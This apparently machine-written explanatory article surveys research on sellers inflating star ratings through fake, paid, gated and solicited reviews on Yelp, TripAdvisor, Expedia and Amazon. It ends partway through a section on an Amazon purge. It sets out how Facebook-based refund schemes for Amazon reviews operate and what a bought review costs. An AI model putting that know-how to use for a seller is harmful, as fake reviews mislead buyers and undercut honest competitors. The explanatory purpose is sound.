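# Sellers optimizing ratings instead of quality through fake and solicited reviews

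## Why sellers work on the rating itself

A consumer review is a customer's published evaluation of a product or business, usually with a score of one to five stars. Review sites and online shops average these scores into a star rating and show it beside the seller's name. Buyers choose by that rating, so sellers gain from a higher one however they get it. Some sellers raise their rating by cooking better or shipping faster. Others write reviews themselves, buy them, or arrange for mostly satisfied customers to post. Restaurants, Amazon merchants and phone app developers have all used some of these last methods. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule against fake reviews.

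### What a rating is for

Diners can't taste a meal before ordering it, so they know less than the owner about how good the food is. Reports from earlier diners narrow that gap. Critics and guidebooks once provided this information for a small part of the market. According to Crosscut's *Help from Yelp* (2011), the Seattle Times had reviewed about 5 percent of the city's restaurants, while Yelp, a US review site for local businesses that opened in 2004, covered 70 percent by 2009.

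Customer reviews help buyers, and sellers would have no reason to fake star ratings if the ratings carried no real information. Using restaurant revenues from Texas, Fang (2022), in *The Effects of Online Review Platforms on Restaurant Revenue*, found that doubling review activity raised the revenue of a good independent restaurant by 5 to 19 percent and cut that of a poor one by a similar amount. Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022), in *Social learning and local consumption amenities*, found that low Yelp ratings make restaurants more likely to close. In their simulations, average restaurant quality rose by about a tenth of a star in the long run.

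A rating is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. *Proxyeconomics*, a theoretical paper on competition judged by numbers, gives two reasons why a proxy and its goal diverge. First, whoever compiles the number has limited time and money and must rely on samples and correlations. A restaurant's rating, for example, samples the few diners who post. Second, competitors will target any proxy they are judged by.

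This second reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people benefit from changing it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the wording that *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A high Yelp average is good evidence of good food as long as no restaurant owner cares about Yelp, because little else produces one. Once the average brings in money, owners look for other ways to raise it. Developers who train AI models to give the answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), face the same problem.

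### What a star is worth

It is hard to tell from sales how much money a Yelp star brings in, because good restaurants get higher ratings but would also have fuller dining rooms without Yelp. Measuring the effect of the rating itself requires comparing restaurants of equal quality that have different ratings.

Rounding lets researchers separate the effect of a rating from the effect of quality. Yelp showed its averages to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.74 appeared with 3.5 stars and one averaging 3.76 appeared with 4. Jeremy Magruder, an economist at Berkeley, explained to the Huffington Post (2012) that customers have judged two such restaurants almost exactly alike, yet the pair look very different on the site. Researchers therefore compare restaurants just below 3.75 with those just above it. Any effect of quality should rise smoothly across this narrow band, so a sudden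 jump at 3.75 is the effect of the extra half star. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works just as well at 3.25 or 4.25, and on any site that rounds. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), a study of Airbnb, lists Yelp, Etsy and Facebook Marketplace as sites that round to the half star.

In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca of Harvard Business School applied the design to revenue, matching Yelp ratings with the revenues that Seattle restaurants reported to the Washington State Department of Revenue from 2003 to 2009. *Yelp Reviews*, by Evans et al., gives the sample size as 3,500 restaurants. One extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 percent. A chart in Mother Jones' *Good Reviews are Good for Business* shows the expected pattern, with revenue staying fairly flat as the average rises, then jumping where the extra half star appears. If the effect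 is proportional, that half star raises revenue by 2.5 to 4.5 percent.

*Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) combined Yelp ratings of 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area with online reservation data to measure whether a party of four could still book a table on a Thursday, Friday or Saturday evening. *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants* (Yang, 2012) reports that going from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance of selling out at peak times from 13 to 34 percent, and going from 3.5 to 4 added another 19 percentage points. The effect on profit is more modest, because a restaurant that sells out at seven may have been nearly full anyway. PhocusWire's *The power of reviews* quotes the study's estimate of 6 to 8 percent more customers for the median restaurant. For a median mid-to-high-end restaurant, the low end of that range comes to about $816 a week in pre-tax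 profit.

That is more per half star than Luca found. San Francisco was Yelp's most active market, which may explain part of the gap. Reservations are also a rougher measure than tax records, because they leave out walk-in customers and restaurants can hold tables back from the online system. PhocusWire also objected that the stars dated from February 2011 and the reservations from July to October 2010. Mismatched dates would put some restaurants on the wrong side of the cutoff, but that should make a jump harder to detect more than create one.

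Smaller rounding steps matter too. Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, rounds its ratings to a tenth of a star. *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (Ma, Sheng and Xie, 2023) linked these ratings to postings on the job board Dice.com. Employers just above a rounding threshold drew about 3 percent more views per posting and 7 percent more applications than those just below.

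All three studies found that ratings had the most effect where people had little other information. Luca found no effect for chain restaurants, whose customers already know what they will get. In San Francisco, the stars made no statistically significant difference to restaurants that appeared in popular guidebooks or newspaper rankings. For the rest, Yang reports that the effect of a half star rose to 27 percent (apparently percentage points). On Glassdoor, the effect was strongest for small and privately held firms. Small and little-known sellers therefore have the most to gain from an extra half star.

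The design depends on owners being unable to choose their side of the line. If owners with an average of 3.70 routinely bought a few reviews to reach 3.76, the group just above the line would contain more than its share of aggressive self-promoters, and their extra revenue might come from the self-promotion. There would also be too many restaurants just above the line and too few just below. Luca looked for this pattern with the McCrary test, a standard statistical check, and did not find it. Anderson and Magruder likewise found no sign of manipulation that would distort their comparison.

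Luca's test detects only manipulation aimed at a rounding threshold. *Does a Daily Deal Promotion Signal a Distressed Business?* (2012) took Luca's result to suggest that businesses were not manipulating Yelp reviews at all, which the test cannot establish. An owner who buys ten reviews without targeting a particular rating creates no cluster of ratings just above the threshold, and neither does one who has spent years nudging favorite regulars to post. Targeting a rating is hard in any case, because Yelp's software excludes reviews it judges unreliable from the displayed rating, and a buyer of reviews cannot know which ones will count.

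So the revenue estimates hold up. Because they measure what an extra half star earns with quality held fixed, they also estimate what a seller would earn by raising the rating half a star without improving quality.

### Four ways to raise a rating without raising quality

Most of the tactics that sellers use fall under one of four headings:

- Invent raters. The seller, or someone the seller hires, posts as a customer who does not exist or never bought anything. A fake review in this sense misrepresents who wrote it, whether they used the product, or what they experienced. Luca and Zervas, in *Fake It Till You Make It*, point out that businesses also write them about their competitors.
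- Pay raters. A real customer gets money, a discount or a free product for writing a review. The experience may be genuine, but the gift can color the account of it, especially if the seller pays only for praise.
- Choose which raters the public hears. The seller asks customers privately how satisfied they are and invites only the happy ones to post (review gating), or hides the bad reviews that come in (review suppression).
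- Choose when to ask. An app can put up its request for a rating just after the user has won a game, and not just after a crash.

A careful reader or software can sometimes catch a fake review because the review itself is false. Choosing which customers to ask for reviews, and when to ask them, leaves no such evidence. Every review can be sincere and the average still misleading, because it omits the reviews that other customers, or the same customers at another time, would have written.

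Asking for reviews can distort ratings even when nobody is trying to flatter a product. In October 2019 Steam, a large online store for PC games, began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Its owner, Valve, said it wanted to hear from more people. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 21.6 million reviews of 315 games, comparing reviews of the same games from just above and just below the three-hour mark, before and after the change. Reviews just above the mark became 4.25 times as numerous as those just below, and the gap in the share of positive reviews widened by 6.6 percentage points. A likely reason is that players who dislike a game have often quit before the third hour, so the request goes mainly to those who stayed.

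Chen and colleagues cite similar findings for hotels that joined a TripAdvisor program for soliciting reviews. The hotels' ratings rose by 0.15 stars and their review counts by 34 percent, while the number of unsolicited reviews fell by 15.5 percent. Asking customers for reviews is not in itself deceptive, and it can bring in moderate opinions that would otherwise go unrecorded. But it also changes the rating, and a seller who decides whom to ask and when has some control over how much.

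In practice, fake and solicited reviews overlap. A former employee of a Chinese drinks shop told Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, about a bonus of 100 to 150 yuan for keeping the shop's rating at 4.9 for a month. The employee often invited friends to place orders and leave glowing reviews. Although the friends had bought drinks, their reviews were of little use to a stranger deciding where to go.

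### A worked example

These shortcuts appeal to sellers partly because of arithmetic. For example, a restaurant with 40 reviews averaging 3.2 displays 3 stars on a site that rounds a plain average to the nearest half star. It needs an average of 3.75 to display 4.

The restaurant's 40 reviews total 128 stars, 22 short of the 150 needed for an average of 3.75. Each fake five-star review is 1.25 stars above that average, so it closes the gap by 1.25. The owner therefore needs 18 fake reviews (22 ÷ 1.25 = 17.6), which bring the average to 218 ÷ 58, or 3.76.

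Now suppose the owner hires a better cook instead, and customers from then on give the restaurant an honest 4.0 on average. The restaurant now deserves 4 stars, but each new review exceeds the target by an average of only 0.25. It therefore needs 22 ÷ 0.25 = 88 new reviews before the site shows 4 stars. If one customer in fifty writes a review, that will take 4,400 customers. If the new cook had raised the honest average to only 3.7, the restaurant would never reach 4 stars, because its new reviews would average below the 3.75 target.

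In general, a restaurant with *n* reviews averaging *R* that wants to reach a higher average *T* needs *n*(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*s* − *T*) new reviews averaging *s*, provided that *s* is above *T*. The formula is the same for sincere and invented reviews, so eighteen delighted regulars whom the owner picks and asks to post have the same effect as eighteen fakes. Hiding bad reviews works even faster. If eight of the original 40 gave one star, removing them leaves 32 reviews with an average of 3.75. Gaining the first half star takes only two invented reviews, which lift the average to 3.29, shown on the site as 3.5. In San Francisco, that half star took restaurants from selling out 13 percent of the time to 34 percent.

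Yang asked Anderson about cheating. Anderson thought it was under control in 2012 because restaurants had so many reviews that fake ones would struggle to outweigh the bad ones. Anderson also expected that customers attracted by a fake review would be disappointed and post their own reviews.

The first reason holds for the restaurants in that study, which had about 450 reviews each on average. With 450 reviews averaging 3.2, an owner would need 198 fakes to show 4 stars. The reason is much weaker elsewhere. Seattle had a total of 60,000 Yelp reviews in 2009, according to Crosscut. If Luca's 3,500 restaurants were roughly the whole city and 70 percent of them had reviews, that is about 25 each. A restaurant with 25 reviews and the same average would need only 11 fakes. New and obscure restaurants, which gain the most from an extra star, are therefore easier to fake ratings for because they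 have few reviews.

Anderson's point about disappointed customers is stronger. A single honest three-star review drops the restaurant with 18 fakes back to 3.5 stars. If its real customers keep rating it 3.2 on average, the owner must add about 11 fakes for every 25 honest reviews to stay at 4. That makes cheating a recurring expense. But at San Francisco's prices, a half star is worth about $800 a week to some kinds of restaurant, so an owner could buy many reviews and still profit.

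## Fake restaurant reviews on Yelp

Restaurant owners can profit from buying reviews, but it is hard to find out how many buy them, because a competent fake looks like any other review and neither the buyer nor the writer has a reason to confess. Michael Luca started this line of research with his work on Yelp and restaurant revenues. He and Georgios Zervas of Boston University used the reviews that Yelp's own software rejects as the closest available record of suspected fakes.

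### What the filter removes

Users can still read these filtered reviews, which Yelp now labels "not recommended", on a separate part of the site. According to Yelp (2026), the software weighs hundreds of signals about a review's quality, its reliability and the writer's activity. It is meant to set aside reviews by people with likely ties to the business, by likely competitors, and by people the business may have solicited. Yelp keeps the details secret because a seller who knew them could write fakes that pass. Zervas, who had spent a year reading reviews, told Evans et al. that outsiders cannot say how the software works, but that it seemed to do a decent job.

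Luca and Zervas treated the reviews that Yelp had filtered as a proxy for fraud. They gathered both published and filtered reviews of Boston-area restaurants. Graslie (2013) reports in *Hunger Games*, an NPR article on the study, that the sample contained 316,415 reviews of 3,625 restaurants from 2004 to 2012. Yelp had filtered roughly 16 percent of these reviews, or about 50,000, but Graslie mistakenly describes all of them as flagged.

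The reviews Yelp filtered out were more extreme than the ones it published, in both directions, as one would expect if people wrote them to move an average. A fake three-star review does almost nothing for a restaurant that averages 3.2, while a five-star review raises its rating and a one-star review lowers a rival's. But extreme ratings alone are weak evidence of fraud, because honest customers are also most likely to post after a very good or very bad meal. Luca and Zervas also found that the filtered share grew considerably over the years. Yelp was becoming more influential in that period, so owners had more to gain from cheating, but Yelp may also have made its filter stricter.

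### Which restaurants cheat

Luca and Zervas also used suspicious reviews to study which restaurants cheat, and found that restaurants were more likely to fake praise when their reputation was weak, meaning that they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Fake reviews are more valuable in both cases. A restaurant with few reviews needs fewer fakes to raise its average, and a run of bad reviews can push a restaurant's average below a rounding threshold and lower its displayed rating by half a star, which a few fake five-star reviews can restore.

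Differences in owners' honesty alone would not explain why fakes appear after a bad month. Luca told Graslie that "this wasn't just a story of a few rotten apples". However, the data do not rule out that only some owners are ever willing to cheat, and that they do so when it benefits them. Loyal regulars may also defend a restaurant after a harsh review, and Yelp's software may filter their sincere praise because it looks solicited.

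Chain restaurants had fewer suspicious reviews than independent ones. Luca had found earlier that Yelp ratings do not affect chains' revenue, so a chain gains little from a better rating. A chain may also have more to lose from faking reviews, because a scandal at one branch can damage the reputation of all the others. The Boston data cannot separate these two explanations.

The last finding is that restaurants facing more competition from similar restaurants received more fake negative reviews. A false story about food poisoning at one Thai restaurant sends diners to the other Thai restaurant down the street but does little for a bakery. Attacking a rival is still usually less efficient than praising one's own restaurant, because the customers a rival loses scatter among all its competitors, while false praise brings customers to the owner who wrote it.

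### How far the filter can be trusted

Everything so far rests on software that misses good fakes and catches some honest reviews. A little algebra shows how much damage this does. Suppose the filter catches a share *h* of the fakes and wrongly removes a share *w* of the honest reviews. If *f* is the true share of fakes, the filtered share is

*F* = *hf* + *w*(1 − *f*).

Yelp's filter flagged 16 percent of restaurant reviews in Boston. If it flagged 80 percent of fake reviews and 10 percent of honest ones, about 9 percent of all reviews were fake. If it flagged 60 percent of fake reviews and only 2 percent of honest ones, about 24 percent were fake. Nobody outside Yelp knows the filter's actual rates, so the 16 percent is not an estimate of how much fraud there was.

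Comparisons between groups of restaurants are more reliable. If the filter's error rates are the same for chains and independents, the gap between their filtered shares is (*h* − *w*) times the gap between their true shares of fakes, where *h* is the share of fake reviews the filter removes and *w* is the share of honest reviews it removes. The errors shrink the gap but cannot reverse it, as long as *h* is greater than *w*.

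Yelp's filter may well have different error rates for different restaurants. A new restaurant's first reviewers are often people who have never posted before, and software that treats new accounts as suspicious will remove many of their honest reviews. Restaurants with few reviews would then look more dishonest than they are. A chain could also look more honest than it is by hiring professionals whose fake reviews pass the filter. Yelp's software also reclassifies reviews, sometimes more than once, so the filtered share depends partly on the day a researcher collects the data.

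Yelp (2012) cites a BusinessWeek report about a business owner in Texas who bought 200 reviews for several sites. Yelp's filter caught every one, while the fakes stayed up on seven other sites. This crude test provides some evidence that the filter catches bulk purchases, but very little about whether it would catch a review that an owner requests from a cousin with an old account.

Luca and Zervas had a better check on their results from stings that Yelp began in 2012. Yelp caught businesses offering money or gifts for reviews and posted warnings on their pages. The evidence against these businesses is the offer itself, so the filter's mistakes cannot have created the pattern. Luca and Zervas report that the data on these businesses support their main results. But the stings caught businesses buying praise for themselves, so they do not provide a comparable check on the finding about attacks.

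A much larger set of caught businesses only partly matches the earlier evidence. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, 2026) compares 749,514 reviews of the 4,963 businesses of all kinds that received such warnings between 2012 and 2023 with reviews of about 150,000 businesses in a data set that Yelp releases for research. The caught businesses had slightly lower ratings, 3.49 stars against 3.59. Their very first reviews gave five stars 51 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for all reviews in the comparison group. Both differences fit the idea that sellers cheat when their reputation is weak or nonexistent.

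Chains, however, made up 10.4 percent of the caught businesses and only 7.4 percent of the comparison group, the opposite of what Luca and Zervas found for restaurants. The two groups differ in more than honesty, since the most common labels among the caught businesses were car dealers, movers and burger restaurants, and the raw percentages don't adjust for that. These figures therefore don't overturn the Boston result, but they are a reason not to assume it holds in every trade.

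*Do Gatekeepers Develop Worse Products?* (Raval, 2023) tested Yelp's filter against evidence from outside the site. Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, sorted local businesses into three quality tiers using complaints to consumer protection bodies, Better Business Bureau grades and review ratings. Among the worst businesses, the reviews Yelp had hidden carried much higher ratings than the ones it published. Among the best, the difference was much smaller. Hiding reviews more or less at random would have produced similar ratings for hidden and published reviews in every tier, so the filter was removing undeserved praise.

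Raval also found that Yelp hid a similar share of reviews at good and bad businesses. This fits less well with Luca and Zervas, since one might expect bad businesses to cheat more. It may be partly because good businesses also solicit reviews, or because the filter removes many honest ones. Luca and Zervas were also describing the circumstances in which a restaurant cheats, such as being new or having a bad month, and these can apply to good restaurants too. A high share of hidden reviews is therefore weak evidence against any particular business.

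Raval found that Google's ratings were about half a star higher than Yelp's for the best businesses and about a full star higher for the worst. One likely reason for the extra half star for the worst businesses is that Google does less to filter out fake reviews, though Raval could not measure how much of it came from fakes.

### Hotels, with no filter involved

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, avoided having to identify fakes by comparing two travel sites. Anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia, a booking site, accepted reviews only from customers who had paid for at least one night at the hotel in the previous six months. Faking a review on Expedia therefore meant buying a room with a credit card, whereas people on the website Fiverr were offering to write hotel reviews for $5. At that price, the 18 fakes in the earlier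 restaurant example would cost $90.

Mayzlin and colleagues studied how the gap between the two sites' ratings varied from hotel to hotel, because the sites attract different people and a direct comparison would be misleading. TripAdvisor's average rating was lower than Expedia's, 3.52 stars against 3.95, even though faking praise was easier on TripAdvisor. For each hotel, they subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. If TripAdvisor users are just harder to please, this gap should be about the same for every hotel, but if rivals are posting fakes, it should be wider for hotels whose neighbors have the most to gain from them. The same subtraction with five-star reviews shows where hotels may be praising themselves.

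To predict who would cheat, they used a model of two competing hotels that can each invent praise for themselves and complaints about the other. Call the price of a room *p* and the strength of customers' preferences for one hotel over the other, apart from quality, *t*. One more unit of apparent quality wins a share 1/(2*t*) of the market and so brings in *p*/(2*t*). The cost is mainly the risk of exposure, which rises with every fake: a hotel that has already put in an amount *e* of false praise pays *δe* for the next unit, where *δ* stands for the damage if someone catches it. A hotel stops when the gain equals the cost, at

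*e* = *p*/(2*δt*).

If the damage from being exposed doubles, the amount of faking halves. The same formula applies to attacks on the rival, but with a separate value for the damage from being exposed as an attacker.

In the model, customers know that hotels post fake reviews, guess correctly how much these inflate ratings, and discount every rating by that amount. The fake reviews fool nobody, but both hotels keep posting them because customers would also discount an honest hotel's rating and conclude that the hotel was terrible. Real travelers cannot correct ratings this exactly, but honest sellers still face pressure to cheat once readers expect some inflation, because an uninflated rating then looks worse than it should.

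Hotels in the study differ in how much damage they would suffer if they were exposed. Archon Hospitality owned 41 of the hotels in the sample, under several brand names. A fake review of one Archon hotel would help only that hotel, but a scandal could hurt all 41. In Ireland, after an executive at the Clare Inn solicited favorable reviews, TripAdvisor put a red warning badge on the hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group, even though they did not share a brand. A person who owns a single hotel risks only that hotel and, unlike an employee of a large company, keeps the profit.

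The data covered 2,931 hotels in medium-sized to large US cities, with about 350,000 reviews from TripAdvisor and 124,000 from Expedia. Mayzlin and colleagues allowed for differences in the hotels' age, price class, location and facilities.

| Hotel's situation | Type of review | Change in TripAdvisor's share relative to Expedia's |
|---|---|---|
| Another hotel within 500 meters | One and two stars | +3.0 percentage points |
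| An independent hotel among those neighbors | One and two stars | +1.7 points |
| A neighbor that belongs to an owner of many hotels | One and two stars | −2.5 points |
| The hotel itself is independent | Five stars | +2.4 points |
| The hotel itself belongs to an owner of many hotels | Five stars | −3.1 points |

Hotels with close neighbors had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, especially if a neighbor was independent, although that extra 1.7 points is only marginally significant. The effect nearly disappeared if a neighbor belonged to a large owner. The first two rows add up to 4.7 points. A hotel with 120 reviews, the average on TripAdvisor, would therefore have about six more fake negative reviews if it were next door to a small independent than if it had no neighbors. Similarly, an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel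 with a large owner.

Six bad reviews out of 120 would lower the average hotel's rating by roughly a tenth of a star, and seven fake five-star reviews would raise it by about as much. On a site that rounds to half stars, a change that small will sometimes alter the rating travelers see. These figures are differences between types of hotel, so if every hotel on TripAdvisor posted ten fake reviews of itself, this method would not detect any of them.

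The study's stronger evidence is for fake bad reviews of neighboring hotels. An innocent explanation would require TripAdvisor users to dislike a hotel because of who owns the building next door, and to dislike it more than Expedia users do, but guests seldom know who owns even the hotel they are staying in. Most of the pattern in bad reviews, including the effect of a neighbor's ownership, remained without any controls for hotel characteristics.

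False praise is harder to establish. Mayzlin and colleagues acknowledge that TripAdvisor users might be fonder of small independent hotels. When they controlled for hotel characteristics, the effects of independence and ownership on five-star reviews fell by about half, which suggests that characteristics they could not measure might explain some of the rest. When they also controlled for different tastes in hotel brands, the effect of independence was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of ownership remained.

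Luca and Zervas relied on Yelp's filter to study restaurants, while Mayzlin and colleagues studied hotels without a filter, and both found more apparent attacks where competition was closer. Errors in Yelp's software cannot explain the agreement, because the hotel study did not use that software. Chain hotels often belong to local franchisees, and most in this sample did not belong to an owner of many hotels. The effect of ownership, which guests cannot see, was more robust than the effect of the brand name. This suggests that the risk of exposure deters fake reviews, in addition to the smaller benefit that well-known brands get from reviews. It may also partly explain why Yelp caught so many chain businesses, if their local owners had little else to lose.

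Neither study settles whether good or bad sellers cheat more. Mayzlin and colleagues recount that theorists had reached opposite answers in 2006. In Mayzlin's earlier model, sellers of worse products spend more on fake reviews. Chrysanthos Dellarocas described a market in which sellers of better products spend more, so the fakes help buyers find them. Raval's finding about overrated bad businesses fits Mayzlin's model better.

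A seller's incentive to post fake negative reviews of competitors also depends on the product. A traveler who avoids one hotel will book another nearby, but someone who reads one book on the Civil War may well buy a second. Authors may therefore gain little by criticizing each other's books, even where they gain from praising their own.

### Public warnings

If sellers fear exposure, a review site can discourage cheating by making exposure more likely or more painful. Yelp introduced consumer alerts in October 2012, starting with nine businesses. Each alert covered the reviews on the business's page for 90 days, or longer if the cheating continued, and linked to screenshots of the evidence. The original message began, "We caught someone red-handed trying to buy reviews for this business" (The Next Web, 2012). Search Engine Land had counted nearly 300 alerts by early 2014.

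Yelp now has two main kinds of alert for manipulated reviews. One is for businesses that offered payment or other rewards for writing, changing or removing a review. The other is for clusters of suspicious praise, such as many positive reviews from a single IP address or from members of a group that trades reviews.

Watson and colleagues tracked ratings before and after the alerts, using the other Yelp businesses as a baseline. New ratings of the caught businesses became unusually high almost four years before the alert. Two quarters before it, they were 0.32 stars above the baseline, or 0.39 for businesses caught offering rewards. The displayed averages rose by less because they also include older reviews. In the quarter when the alert went up, new ratings returned to the baseline. They stayed close to it over the following three years, though businesses caught with suspicious clusters were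 about a tenth of a star above it again at the end.

Yelp's alerts appear to deter fake reviews, but Yelp chooses which businesses to warn by criteria it does not publish. It presumably looks for bursts of praise, which would partly explain the peak shortly before an alert. It also removes the offending reviews from the rating at the same time as the alert. The figures do show that years of inflated ratings left no lasting advantage, since ratings returned to where they would otherwise have been once the fake reviews stopped.

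An alert about fake reviews drives customers away from a business, or at least reduces their goodwill. In an experiment, Watson and colleagues showed 303 people a café's Yelp page, which included an alert for half of them. Those who saw the alert rated their intention to choose or recommend the café at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the others. They also rated Yelp's integrity higher, at 5.2 compared with 4.5. Exposing cheats can therefore increase trust in a site, even though each alert reminds readers that fake reviews exist.

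Yelp received about 22 million reviews in 2025. Its software recommended about 70 percent of them and filtered 17 percent, close to the share that Luca and Zervas found in Boston more than a decade earlier. Staff removed another 11 percent, and reviewers withdrew 2 percent. The removals include every review from accounts that Yelp closed for breaking its rules, and most of the 1.3 million accounts closed that year belonged to scammers posing as airline phone support, so the removals don't measure how many fakes came from sellers. Yelp forbids AI-written reviews even from real customers, and its systems filtered nearly 500,000 reviews that they flagged as likely AI-written, a little over 2 percent of the total.

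Of the 1,955 alerts that Yelp placed in 2025, about 1,450 went to businesses in the news whose pages had filled with comments from people who had never been customers. Far fewer were for cheating by sellers, with 363 for suspicious clusters of praise and 128 for offering rewards. In 2024, according to Yelp (2025), the company warned consumers about nearly 550 businesses involved in manipulating reviews. It also added a history of past alerts to business pages, which makes the penalty last longer than 90 days.

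In 2025, Yelp sent warnings explaining its rules to another 527 businesses, each suspected of a single paid or rewarded review. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 3.7 million reviews it filtered. An owner who buys a few reviews may lose them to the filter but has little reason to expect a public alert.

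## Five-star reviews bought for Amazon products

Expedia made fake hotel reviews expensive by accepting reviews only from guests who had paid for a room. Amazon has a weaker safeguard, which is to label a review "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product on Amazon. Sellers get this label on fake reviews by having reviewers buy the product and then refunding them.

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) sent research assistants into the Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, noted which products the sellers were promoting, and followed those products on Amazon. The sellers' written requests identified the products they wanted fake reviews for, whereas researchers studying Yelp and TripAdvisor had to infer where the fakes were. The study is also the first chapter of a doctoral thesis, He (2023), *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and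 Innovation*, which gives the fullest account of the results.

### How the refund scheme works

Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between late March and mid-October 2020, the researchers found about 23 active groups a day, each averaging 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day. The same people often belonged to several groups, so adding up the members would overstate the size of the market. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

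A seller posts a photo of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews", and interested members reply by private message. The seller sends them a few search terms instead of a link, because Amazon's software might notice a stream of buyers arriving from the same place. Each reviewer types the terms into Amazon, recognizes the product from its photo or title, and orders it at full price.

Sellers want long, detailed reviews with photos or videos, and they accept only reviewers in the United States whose Amazon accounts have a history of reviews. According to a 2021 draft by He and colleagues, sellers usually ask reviewers to wait ten days before posting, though reviewers who want their money sooner don't always wait. Once the five-star review is up, the seller refunds the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee.

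Most reviewers are paid only with the free product. About 15 percent of the products also came with a cash commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Unlike openly incentivized reviews, these reviews earn payment only if they give five stars, and shoppers never learn of the payment. Many reviewers never use the product or even open the box.

### What a fake review costs

Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The reviewer pays Amazon $25 plus about $1.64 in sales tax. Amazon keeps a commission of 8 percent in some product categories and 15 percent in most others. At 8 percent, it pays the seller $23, and the seller then refunds the reviewer $26.64 and pays PayPal about 73 cents. The seller has lost about $4.40 in cash and given away a product that cost $15, so the review costs about $19.40.

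He and colleagues put this into a formula. Call the price *P*, the seller's gross margin *m* (the share of the price left after the cost of making the product), the tax rate *t*, PayPal's fee *f* and Amazon's commission *c*. A fake review without a cash commission costs *P*(1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*), and each extra sale to a real customer earns *P*(*m* − *c*). The review therefore pays for itself if it brings in

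(1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*) ÷ (*m* − *c*)

extra sales. The price cancels out, so the margin is what matters. The $25 product has a margin of 40 percent and needs 2.4 extra sales per fake review. If it cost $20 to make, it would need 8.1. At a margin of about 63 percent, one extra sale is enough, and He and colleagues believe that many cheap Chinese imports have margins of roughly that size. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment.

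The purchase requirement raises the price of cheating. Eighteen fakes, the number in the earlier restaurant example, would cost about $350 for this product, compared with $90 for hotel reviews at $5 each. The requirement also discourages attacks on competitors, because a seller who wanted a fake complaint about a rival's product would have to pay the rival full price for that product. For this reason, He and colleagues expect few of the fake negative reviews that earlier researchers found for hotels and restaurants.

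### Which products buy reviews

From October 2019 to June 2020, the research assistants picked about 1,500 products from the groups more or less at random, ignoring the type of product and the wording of the post. They used the dates of the first and last posts they saw for a product as the approximate start and end of its campaign. The researchers then collected new reviews daily, sales ranks twice a week, and the full set of reviews twice a month to see which ones Amazon had deleted.

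Amazon does not publish how many units a product sells, so the assistants worked this out for 683 of the products by tracking stock. Every two days, they added units of each product to a shopping cart until the site showed how many were in stock. The drop in stock between checks gave the number sold.

The table compares the products in the sample, at the time of their first observed post, with products that appeared in the same search results.

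| | Products buying reviews | Products in the same search results |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.4 stars | 4.2 stars |
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Median time on Amazon | 156 days | 466 days |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |

The products whose sellers bought reviews were newer than their competitors, but few were brand new. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon when their sellers began recruiting reviewers, and about 8 percent had no reviews. The products came from many categories, and the most common, humidifiers, made up about 1 percent of the sample. Almost none belonged to a well-known brand, which fits Luca's finding that ratings matter little to chains. The researchers found trademark records for the sellers of about 70 percent of the products, and 84 percent of those products came from China, mostly from the manufacturing cities of Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

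The high starting ratings seem to conflict with the Boston study, in which restaurants cheated when their reputation was weak. But the sellers may have inflated those ratings through earlier campaigns that the assistants never saw. Sales of these products had also been falling for several weeks before the first post, which put a seller with a 4.4 average in much the same position as a restaurant owner after a bad month.

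### What the sellers gained

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the number of new reviews stayed high for more than a month, partly because higher sales brought in reviews from real customers.

A few fake reviews can visibly raise a product's rating. On a plain average, ten fake five-star reviews lift a product with 45 reviews from 4.4 to 4.5 stars. For the $25 product, the ten reviews would cost about $190.

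Estimated unit sales rose by about a quarter. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and mostly kept their better position for at least two months after recruiting ended, but sales began to fall soon after the last post. The median campaign lasted six days, though some long ones raised the mean to 23.

Amazon removed many of the fake reviews, but slowly. It eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of these products, compared with 23 percent for competing products whose sellers the researchers never saw recruiting reviewers. The 23 percent may mean that some competitors bought reviews elsewhere, or that Amazon also deletes many honest reviews.

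Most of the deleted reviews gave five stars. On average they were longer than the surviving ones and had more photos, and 98 percent carried the verified label. Sellers ask reviewers for long texts and photos, so Amazon seems to have deleted many of the bought reviews. But the median time to deletion was 53 days, and the mean was over 100. By then most campaigns had ended and the sellers had made their extra sales.

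The researchers did not see Amazon ban sellers or remove products for buying reviews, and Amazon did not lower those products in its search results. A thesis by He suggests that lowering a product's search position when Amazon deletes its fake reviews could turn buying reviews from profitable to very unprofitable.

### The purge of March 2020

These gains do not show how much the fake reviews contributed. Many sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising during a campaign, and some may have timed the campaign to a rise or fall in demand. The researchers needed a comparison group of sellers who had tried to buy reviews in the same way but failed to get the benefit.

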